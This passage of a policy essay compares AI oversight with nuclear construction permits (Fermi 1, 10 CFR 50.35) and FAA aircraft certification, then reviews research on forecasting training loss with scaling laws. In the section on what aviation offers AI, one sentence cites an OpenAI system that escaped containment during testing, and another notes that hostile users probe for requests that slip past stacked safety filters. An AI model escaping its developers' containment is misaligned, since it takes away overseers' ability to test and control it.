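The unions took the case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where two of the three judges voted to set the permit aside (*International Union v. United States*, 1960). They read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the same safety finding before construction as before operation. In their view, the eight extra words had changed the finding from one that the reactor could run safely to one that safety was likely enough to justify a provisional permit. They concluded that predictions about the future course of science did not meet the Act's requirement.

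The D.C. Circuit also objected to the site because about two million people lived within 30 miles of it. The Commission's own study had estimated that a major accident at a large reactor, though very unlikely, could kill people up to 15 miles away. The court held that the Commission needed "compelling reasons" to expose so many people to that possibility.

On 12 June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the decision, seven to two, and restored the permit. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had planned a step-by-step procedure and that the Act required a definitive safety finding only before operation. The Commission's regulation allowed it to issue a permit on incomplete information about a "general type" of reactor. Brennan thought this sensible in a fast-changing field, since engineers might solve a problem "in the very process of construction itself". The Commission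 had followed the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee overseeing it had never proposed a change. Neither the Act nor the regulations mentioned compelling reasons.

Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. Douglas pointed out that the Act treats a construction permit as a licence, and that according to a congressional report on the bill, the Commission must issue an operating licence if the company built what the permit allowed. On that reading, the Commission had to settle safety before construction, because it could not refuse the operating licence on safety grounds later. The majority answered that the report's sentence must have been a mistake, because the Act lists further conditions for an operating licence.

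The justices were deciding what the law required and did not need to determine whether the reactor was safe. The unions did not dispute that substantial evidence supported the Commission's limited finding.

### The money already spent

The timing mattered because a finished plant puts pressure on the regulator. Senator Hubert Humphrey had warned in 1954, when Congress was debating the Act, that if the Commission allowed construction and left the licence for later, there would be "considerable pressure, and justifiably so" to approve the completed reactor. He proposed an amendment to prevent this but withdrew it after the bill's manager told him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. The two courts disagreed about what that assurance meant.

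PRDC estimated that the project would cost $44 million. The D.C. Circuit thought that once a company had spent that much, pressure to let it operate without adequate assurance of safety "will be great and may be irresistible". Douglas agreed and added that the agency would have a motive of its own: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

The majority replied that the law barred the Commission from considering PRDC's investment. The company had known from the start that it might lose everything. Before it could operate the plant, it would have to file a full hazards report, the safety advisers would have to report publicly, and the unions could contest the licence at a hearing and then in court. PRDC would also have to raise the power in steps and satisfy the Commission at each one. Warren Burger, who dissented in the appeals court and later became chief justice, called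 the project "a scientific gamble" by companies that could afford to lose. He could not believe that commissioners under oath would let a dangerous plant run in order to rescue those companies.

In 1954 utility executives complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then be unable to get a licence, so they evidently thought refusal was possible. But most of the majority's answer concerns what commissioners were allowed to consider, whereas Humphrey and Douglas worried about what would influence them in practice. A rule against considering money is hard to enforce when the standard is as loose as "reasonable assurance".

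The pressure also began well before PRDC applied to operate the reactor. The last part of the reactor assembly arrived in May 1959, the same month the Commission issued its final decision to let the permit stand. PRDC kept building during its appeal to the Supreme Court, and had largely built the reactor by the time the Court ruled on whether it could.

### The licence, the meltdown and the closure

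The Commission had argued that doing research during construction would save several years. PRDC had planned to start the reactor in 1959 or 1960. But tests showed that the fuel would last only a third as long as predicted and could swell enough to restrict the flow of coolant. The sodium also reacted with graphite shielding, which delayed the project by another 15 months. The Commission issued a provisional operating licence in 1963, and the reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 23 August. EBR-II, one of the reactors whose results the Commission had hoped to use, did not start up with its sodium coolant until that November.

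PRDC then raised the power slowly. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1969) reports that the reactor stayed below 1 megawatt of heat until late December 1965. By then the company had a licence for up to 200 megawatts. The reactor reached 20 megawatts in January 1966, 67 in April and 100 in July.

In June, the tests showed that sodium leaving one part of the core was 20 to 25 percent hotter than elsewhere, and by August the difference was 40 to 47 percent, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016). Staff suspected faulty thermometers, moved four fuel assemblies to check, and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, at about 15 percent power, the operators noticed that the control rods were further out of the core than they should have been. Radiation alarms sounded at 3:09, and the operators shut the reactor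 down 11 minutes later, by which time two fuel assemblies had partly melted.

A safety device caused the accident. PRDC's engineers had worried that fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom of the reactor vessel and restart the chain reaction, so they installed a cone there to spread the fuel out. In 1959 they covered the cone with six triangular plates of zirconium, which withstands higher temperatures than steel. Two plates later came off. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that investigators thought the flowing sodium had pushed them away from their screws. Touran (2022) writes that the resulting blockage cut off 97 percent of the coolant to the assemblies that melted.

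The second of the two plates found probably did most of the damage, though Lochbaum blames both. Workers removed a crumpled plate in March 1968, and in November, after draining the sodium, they found the second near the underside of the core. Costello thought the second plate was more likely to have blocked the flow because it had a broad, flat surface.

The containment building kept the radioactive material in, but the repairs took almost four years. PRDC decided that the cone and the remaining plates served no useful purpose, removed them, and restarted the reactor in July 1970. By then the project had cost $132 million, three times the estimate that had been before the courts. The Commission stopped charging for the fuel in 1971 to help keep the plant going. In August 1972, with the original fuel nearly used up, the Commission refused to extend the licence, and PRDC closed the reactor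 that November.

### Who was right?

The Commission licensed the finished reactor, as Douglas had expected. But it might have done so on the merits, since engineers had learned much about breeders by 1963. Strauss had been ready to attend the groundbreaking before anyone had spent much on construction, which suggests that the Commission's enthusiasm for breeders mattered at least as much as the money PRDC had spent. The Commission's refusal in 1972 is weak evidence for the majority's view, because little of the project was left to save by then.

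The meltdown also does not show that the Commission should have settled safety before construction. PRDC's 1956 design did not include the zirconium plates, so even a thorough review that year would have missed them. The experts had worried about how k would respond to heat and what melted fuel might do, but the part that failed was one of these plates, which PRDC had added to deal with melted fuel. The later review of the completed plant, which the majority trusted to protect the public, also missed the danger; PRDC had not put the plates on its drawings. Douglas's approach might have helped indirectly, by forcing the company to finish its design and justify late changes.

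Raising the power gradually did limit the damage, because the core had run so little that it held far less radioactive material than it would have after a long period at full power. The slow increase also gave the staff months of warning, but they carried on. The majority had expected the Commission to check each increase, but one licence covered every power level up to 200 megawatts, and PRDC was largely responsible for the tests in between.

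Fermi 1 shows that an American regulator could lawfully approve construction under deep uncertainty. It can't show how often money already spent sways a regulator, which would require comparing it with other doubtful plants. The later record is mixed. In 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related work at the almost complete Zimmer plant in Ohio, and the owners converted it to burn coal. In January 1984 an NRC board refused a licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, but Byron got one that autumn after further inspections. Both disputes were about construction quality, which inspectors can check, rather than whether a new type of reactor could be safe.

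### The exception becomes the rule

The regulation behind Fermi's permit, 10 CFR 50.35, was meant for applicants who could not yet supply all the technical information. According to the NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the Commission planned to replace each provisional permit with a final one but almost never did. In 1970 the Commission dropped the word "provisional" but kept the criteria, which have not changed since.

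FindLaw reproduces the current text. When an application is incomplete, the NRC must make these findings before it issues a construction permit:

| What the NRC must find | What this would have covered at Fermi 1 |
|---|---|
| The applicant has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria, and identified the major safety features | The breeder core, sodium cooling, shutdown rods and containment building |
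| Missing information can reasonably wait, and the final safety analysis report will supply it | The details due in the final hazards report |
| The applicant has described any safety features that need research and will carry out a programme reasonably designed to resolve the open questions | Experiments on how the core responds to heat and on how fuel melts |
| There is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest completion date in its application | The expectation that results would arrive before start-up |
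| There is reasonable assurance that the plant can operate at the site without undue risk | Finding 22 |

The permit allows construction but does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and gets it. The NRC can require regular progress reports on the research. The agency's undated *Draft Supporting Statement for Periodic Research and Development Reports* says it had received none in three years, perhaps because companies were building so little. Before the plant can operate, the applicant must submit its complete safety analysis, and the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the final design will not endanger the public.

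The current rule is stricter than the 1956 rule, which required applicants only to list the missing information, explain why it was missing and say roughly when it would arrive. Applicants must now identify the open safety questions and have a research programme to resolve them. But the programme can cover only questions that someone has thought to ask, and nobody at PRDC seems to have asked what would happen if a zirconium plate came loose.

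The version for Part 53, the new optional licensing route, is nearly identical. Section 53.1333 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuance of construction permits*, requires the NRC to make the same findings about missing information, research and risk. The design description no longer has to include the main engineering criteria, and the site criteria come from Part 53. The section also requires a report from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the Commission overrode in 1956. In September 2026 the NRC was still planning a rule titled "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), but the milder change it announced in November keeps the committee.

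The NRC still uses the older rule for unfamiliar designs. In March 2026 it granted TerraPower a Part 50 construction permit for another sodium-cooled fast reactor, in Kemmerer, Wyoming, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026). It was the first permit in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor cooled by something other than ordinary water, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). Construction began in April.

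The July proposal would let companies spend money even earlier. A company could begin construction, subject to conditions on safety, security and environmental review, as soon as the NRC had formally accepted its application for review, before the agency had made any of the findings in the table. If the commissioners adopt this part of the proposal, Humphrey's objection will apply to the construction permit as well as the operating licence.

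## How aircraft certification treats new designs

Aviation regulators make their main decision later than nuclear regulators. An American manufacturer can design an airliner and build the first one without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer needs a permit to fly this prototype, and the FAA approves the design only after a long series of test flights. Some failures are too rare to appear in any test programme, so the FAA relies on calculation for those.

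### From a drawing to a fleet

A company applies early for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the application only has to include a three-view drawing and whatever preliminary data the company has. The FAA and the company then settle the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. According to the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, these are normally the requirements in force on the day of the application, plus any special conditions. For an airliner, the set stays fixed for five years. They also agree how the company will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, ground test or flight test.

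Structural engineers calculate the highest load a wing should meet in service, and the wing has to carry 1.5 times that load for three seconds. Manufacturers usually check this by bending the wings of a full-size airframe in a test rig. In 2006 the Airbus A380's wing broke in this test at 1.45 times the highest expected load. Airbus had to strengthen the wing, but its engineers had come within about 3 percent of the requirement on the largest airliner ever built.

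The company needs an experimental certificate to fly the prototype. The prototype may not carry paying passengers, and its first flights must be over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic. These limits matter because predictions are sometimes wrong. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico during a test of take-offs with one engine throttled back, killing all four people on board. Gulfstream had overestimated the angle to the oncoming air at which the wing would stall near the ground, and had misread two warnings on earlier test flights. It corrected the take-off speeds, and the FAA certified the jet in 2012.

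After the FAA reviews the manufacturer's own test results, FAA pilots fly official tests. The aircraft must also fly for at least 300 hours if its type of turbine engine is new to certified aircraft, or 150 hours if not. The FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf.

The type certificate covers only the design. A production certificate then allows the company to build copies, and each copy gets its own airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers and airlines must report specified kinds of in-service failure. If a problem is likely to affect other aircraft of the same type, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying them.

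### One in a billion

Even the several thousand hours of flying in a large test programme can't be relied on to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million hours. The FAA's guidance on failures in aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a tolerable frequency for each failure according to how bad the result would be.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average frequency |
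|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the new airliner to have fewer than one such system-caused accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of that limit, one in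 a billion flight hours. The target rests on rough estimates and a convenient assumption, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to demonstrate the target directly, by flying until it could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in a billion. If failures occur at random and none happens during the test, the time needed is

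T = −ln(0.05) / 10^-9 ≈ 3 billion flight hours

The test would take ten aircraft flying day and night about 34,000 years, and a single failure would lengthen it. At NASA, Butler and Finelli made a similar estimate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They found that even 10,000 units running at once would need an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

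Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, using fault trees like those in a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose a control has a main channel and a backup, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If both work at the start of a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion, well within the target. But if the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action about 0.5 percent of the time on average. The combined failure rate then rises to 5 in 100 million, fifty times the target, and the manufacturer has to add an automatic check, shorten the maintenance interval or add another channel.

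The FAA puts limited trust in calculated failure probabilities. It acknowledges in its guidance that component data are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, and it accepts a result up to three times the target. A separate rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, therefore matters more than the calculations. Multiple failures count as one unless the company can show that they are independent. For systems too new to have good data, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design, which the company may relax after the fleet has gained experience. The agency also considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. The analyst may assume that the pilots respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the response isn't too much work.

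### Features the rules did not foresee

When a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, according to the regulation as reproduced by the repair-station association ARSA (2024). *Airworthiness standards*, an FAA notice for a small jet called the Javelin, explains that special conditions become part of the certification basis and at first apply only to the model they were written for.

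Boeing's 787 shows how this works and how it can fail. Boeing chose large lithium-ion batteries for the aircraft, but the existing rules were written when aircraft used older types of battery that were much less prone to fire. In 2007, two years before the first flight, the FAA issued special conditions that required, among other things, a design that prevented self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. Boeing ran tests and estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

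In January 2013, two Boeing 787 batteries overheated and gave off smoke within ten days. The whole fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours, so the failure rate was roughly 400 times the estimate. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. Three months later it approved a redesign, even though investigators had not yet found the root cause. Boeing had added insulation between the battery's cells and put the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside. The FAA had identified the hazard years in advance, but the estimate of how often it would occur was badly wrong. The agency let the aircraft fly again largely because the new design contained battery failures, which made safety less dependent on predicting their frequency.

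### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can run a thousand valves on a bench and count how many fail. This doesn't work for software, because a program does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start and cause failures only when particular inputs trigger them. Adding a second computer that runs the same program doesn't help, since both will fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write different versions doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently.

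They also tested whether engineers could extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to 0.08 percent after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 in 10^15 per input to meet their target. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

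Other researchers are less absolute. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Neither position supports a figure close to one in a billion for a large flight-control program.

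The FAA judges how a company developed an aircraft's software. The main industry standard, DO-178C, is stricter the more harm a malfunction could do. At the strictest level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. Tests must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. Someone other than the author must verify many of these steps.

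This gives good reason to believe that the program meets its requirements, but nobody can convert that confidence into a failure rate. It also helps little if the requirements are wrong.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS read the angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

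Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and classified the failure as "major". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the federal accident investigators, lists four assumptions behind the assessment. Pilots would readily recognise the movement and be able to counter it with the normal controls. Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength. Pilots would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the controls, and they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing expected pilots to react within four seconds.

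Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A real sensor fault would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the test left out most of what would confuse a crew.

Some Boeing staff saw the danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept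 the same classification. Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system, and the FAA gave it no special attention.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people. A different Lion Air crew had recovered from the same fault the day before the first crash, but with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The assessment was based on the assumption that an ordinary crew of two would recover promptly.

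Boeing's classification of the failure as "major" did more harm than any error in the failure rate. The MAX had flown very roughly a million hours when regulators grounded it. The limit for a "major" failure is one in 100,000 hours, so two sensor faults of this kind would have been well within it. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor. The calculation depended on a judgement about how pilots would behave, which nobody had tested properly. An international panel quoted by the committee found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

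The reporting system worked only partly. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive telling pilots how to respond. According to FlightGlobal, the agency estimated in December that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That is a crash every few years for decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came 14 weeks after the estimate.

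An FAA review after the first crash had found no violation of its rules in the certification of MCAS. The committee concluded that if a compliant design could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once each time the angle became too steep, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The next month, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and tightened the FAA's control over company employees who act on its behalf. In 2024 the FAA issued guidance that manufacturers should document failures and pilots' response times clearly, and consult pilots and specialists on whether crews will recognise a warning, but there is still no method in the guidance for calculating how often crews will miss one.

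### How much of this AI has

As with reactors, the largest difference from AI is that engineers can rely on physics, which Airbus used to calculate the strength of a wing larger than any it had built. Aircraft designs also change slowly. The MAX drew on half a century of experience with the 737, and even then a modest addition to the design led to fatal crashes. AI companies release a new frontier model within months of the last, often with skills the previous one lacked.

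A trained model has no components with separate failure histories, and no written requirements that engineers could trace through its weights. The safeguards around it are more like aircraft parts, since a developer can measure, for example, how often a filter misses a dangerous request. But multiplying the miss rates of several filters assumes that they fail independently, and a hostile user will search for a request that gets past them all. The FAA's guidance explicitly excludes sabotage from the external events it considers, so aviation offers little help with such attacks.

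AI developers have an advantage in testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a day would need only 16 months of testing instead of a million years, because testers could run it much faster than real time. A developer can likewise put a model through millions of trial conversations and measure moderately rare failures directly. These measurements are informative only if the trials resemble real use. That is harder to ensure for a general-purpose model, whose users can ask it for anything, than for an airliner, which has approved speeds and altitudes, trained pilots and a maintenance schedule.

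Aviation's incident reporting is easier to copy for AI than its certification. The European Union and California already require reports of serious AI incidents, though neither has anything comparable to aviation's decades of independent investigation. A company that keeps its model's weights private can also correct every copy at once, while airlines have to modify aircraft one by one.

The experimental certificate is harder to copy for AI. The FAA can keep a prototype aircraft away from cities, which limits where it can crash, but a developer may be unable to contain a model under test, as OpenAI's escaped system showed.

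## Experiments on predicting training loss

Training loss is more like what engineers calculate for a reactor or a wing than anything else an AI developer might forecast before a large run. Researchers predict it by fitting a scaling law to small models and extrapolating to larger ones. The forecasts are often accurate to within a few percent, but only under conditions that researchers took years to work out.

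### The formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training loss is the average over a huge number of tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

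The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss when pretraining ends, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing isn't fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

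The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. To test their analysis, the team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, which is 5.9 × 10^23 here. With ten times as much compute, a developer could make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger. The penalties would fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86.

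Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by less than 4 percent. Because the curve is so flat, a 1 percent error in the forecast is about as large as the improvement a developer would get from 70 percent more compute.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 245 of the models from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Their reported margin of error was also so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

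| Compute | Loss with published constants | Loss with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The published and corrected constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, about six times the 10^26 threshold in the American bills, the published constants predict a loss below the minimum that the corrected constants allow at any scale.

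### Conflicting advice on model size

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, found similarly smooth curves but drew a different conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. This advice influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

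Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Their published formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. Limited data accounts for 0.25 of that and limited model size for only 0.05, so Gopher was much too large for its dataset. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and did better on nearly every test, but a compute threshold would have treated the two models alike.

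The conflict wasn't explained until 2024, when Porian, Wortsman and colleagues published *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started from a close copy of the 2020 setup and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, which is 0.5 if model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

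When Porian's team copied the old setup, they got an exponent of 0.84. Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered it to 0.71. The older study had also increased the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, over a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and shortening it gave 0.60. Correcting the way the learning rate declined later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the older result, only lowered the exponent to 0.57. When Porian's team instead kept the rate constant after warm-up and tuned the training settings separately for each model size, they got 0.50.

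The uncorrected data had fitted their line with an R² of 0.999, so the good fit had not revealed the mistakes. The errors tilted the line because they affected small models more than large ones. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later showed the same effect by deliberately distorting Chinchilla's parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponents almost unchanged, but errors that varied with model size altered them.

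### How much tuning small models need

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University found that tuning hyperparameters matters more than anything else in estimating a scaling law. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each size, they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best results.

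With 4 random hyperparameter combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. A law emerged at 64, but its predictions were imprecise. An accurate law required 256. Small models are hard to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations will probably train the small models badly and get a misleading curve.

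Long extrapolations remained unreliable even with thorough tuning. When the team fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the floor, E, is hard to estimate until the loss has nearly stopped falling. As a result, the same training runs supported opposite forecasts for two model designs that differ in where they place their normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. The currently standard design would eventually fall behind, at sizes beyond those tested, if each design had its own floor, but would stay ahead if both shared one.

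These models are tiny. Trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest would take about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 in the American bills. Frontier developers can use bigger trial models, which are easier to tune, so we can't judge from these experiments how accurate their forecasts are. The experiments do suggest that a regulator should ask applicants to show how thoroughly they tuned their small models, because a smooth curve through a few of them is otherwise weak evidence. The tuning takes relatively little compute, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

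### When the forecasts hold

Forecasts of a large model's loss can be accurate when the small models they are based on share its kind of data, architecture and training recipe. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to Chinchilla data from models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of the larger models. The average error was 1.3 percent for a power law and 0.8 percent for a more flexible formula. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same formula to 136 results from models trained on particle-physics data, but those results could not determine the loss floor.

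Even an accurate prediction of loss can leave great uncertainty about the compute needed to reach it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and searched for formulas that fitted each set at least as well as the one produced by the standard method. They then extrapolated these formulas to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. On a curve as flat as Chinchilla's, that corresponds to a difference of only about 0.08 to 0.13 in loss. Some of the spread came from imperfect fitting, but their tests on artificial data showed that almost equally good fits can also diverge widely.

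Changing any of the shared conditions can spoil a forecast:

- **Data.** The constants depend on the text and the fitting method. For Gopher's compute budget, one of Hoffmann and colleagues' fits recommended 40 billion parameters and another, on a different dataset, 73 billion, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out. Their models also saw less than one full pass through the data, so the formula does not account for repeated text.
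- **Architecture.** Kaplan and colleagues found that making a model deeper and narrower, or the reverse, changed the loss by only a few percent. Larger changes in design need a new set of small models.
- **Length of training.** Developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. In the experiments for *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), models trained for extremely long periods kept improving, but more slowly than the formula predicted.

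Frontier developers change their data and methods with every generation of models. They can still forecast the loss if they repeat the small experiments with the new data and methods, but a regulator could not simply reuse the previous generation's formula. The regulator would also need details that researchers often leave out. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found serious gaps in their descriptions of their methods.

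*Meta Models* (2026) describes a timestamped forecast that researchers published in August 2026 for a large training run by the open-source project Marin. They also saved a forecast from Marin's own scaling law, which used only smaller runs. Over the next 14 measurements, Marin's law was off by an average of 0.058. The researchers' method was off by 0.079 when it used only the smaller runs, but by just 0.022 when it could also use the first 4 percent of the large run. The run crashed in September after about 15 percent of the planned training, so nobody could check either forecast of the final loss.

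### A calculation without a hazard

A good loss forecast resembles an engineering calculation in form. Like the approximation for a reactor's decay heat, it is a simple formula with fitted constants and powers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules. But physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, and AI researchers have no comparable derivation for the constants in their laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model. Kaplan's team also calculated that their equations would contradict each other at very roughly 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, so they knew the trends had to break down by that point.

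A safety regulator most needs to know what dangerous things a model will be able to do, and even a perfect forecast of its loss would not show that. The NRC can limit the temperature of a reactor's cladding because experiments have shown what happens when it gets too hot, but nobody has identified a loss at which a model becomes able to break into a computer network. Loss is also an average, so a large change in one skill can barely affect it. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on understanding software flaws, and that the probability a model gives to the right token in those places rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. Its average loss falls by only 0.0045, less than a quarter of a 1 percent forecasting error. Two models with the same average loss may therefore have different abilities, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

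Loss is also a poor guide to some kinds of conduct. Hoffmann and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and compared the results with Gopher's. The average scores were almost the same, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, although Chinchilla was much better at predicting text. The forecast also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out whatever post-training adds.

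"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models could do. It compared this to economic growth, which can look steady in total without showing which technologies drive it.

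## Experiments on predicting specific capabilities

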